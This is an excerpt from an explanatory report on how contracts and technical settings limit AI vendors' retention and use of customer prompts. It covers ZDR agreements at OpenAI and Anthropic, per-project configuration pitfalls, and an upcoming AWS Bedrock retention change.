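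Someone with authority can override a contract without breaking it, as a court did in 2025. In 2026 Anthropic set new retention conditions for new models, and firms with zero data retention (ZDR) agreements had no claim against it because they could keep the old terms for the old models. Technical controls mainly fail through mistakes and attacks. Engineers can fix a mistake once someone finds it, and customers can sometimes find it first by reading their own logs.

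However, only a contract can limit the purpose of a use. Software can stop Anthropic's employees from opening the Leeds memo, but once a vendor's program has the text, no key or chip can show whether the vendor is analysing it for the engineering firm's benefit or its own. European law requires a contract on this point anyway, and the customer can use the contract to seek compensation.

The table lists the same verifier for ZDR as for the promise to delete. Customers cannot see whether the vendor has stored a prompt, so ZDR is a contractual promise about a technical fact. The best public evidence that OpenAI kept this promise comes from the 2025 order. The company stated during the lawsuit that the order did not affect ZDR customers, and it would have risked sanctions by concealing stored data from the court.

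### Technical controls that depend on a setting

Most of these protections apply only on request, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes how many customers have ZDR. An approved OpenAI customer can also configure each project separately. A new project can follow the organisation's rule through the "default" option, but a project set to "None" has no protection, even if every other project in the firm has ZDR.

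EFS has the same weakness, because customers must separately turn on customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review. A firm that sets up the storage but overlooks the review setting might wrongly believe it has ruled out any Anthropic employee being able to read its prompts.

Until 31 December 2026, AWS gives zero retention to Bedrock customers who are eligible for EFS. After that, it will keep all their traffic to the affected models for up to 30 days to detect abuse. Customers who want that data in their own storage will have to set this up, and the new retention will apply even to those who overlook the date and change nothing.
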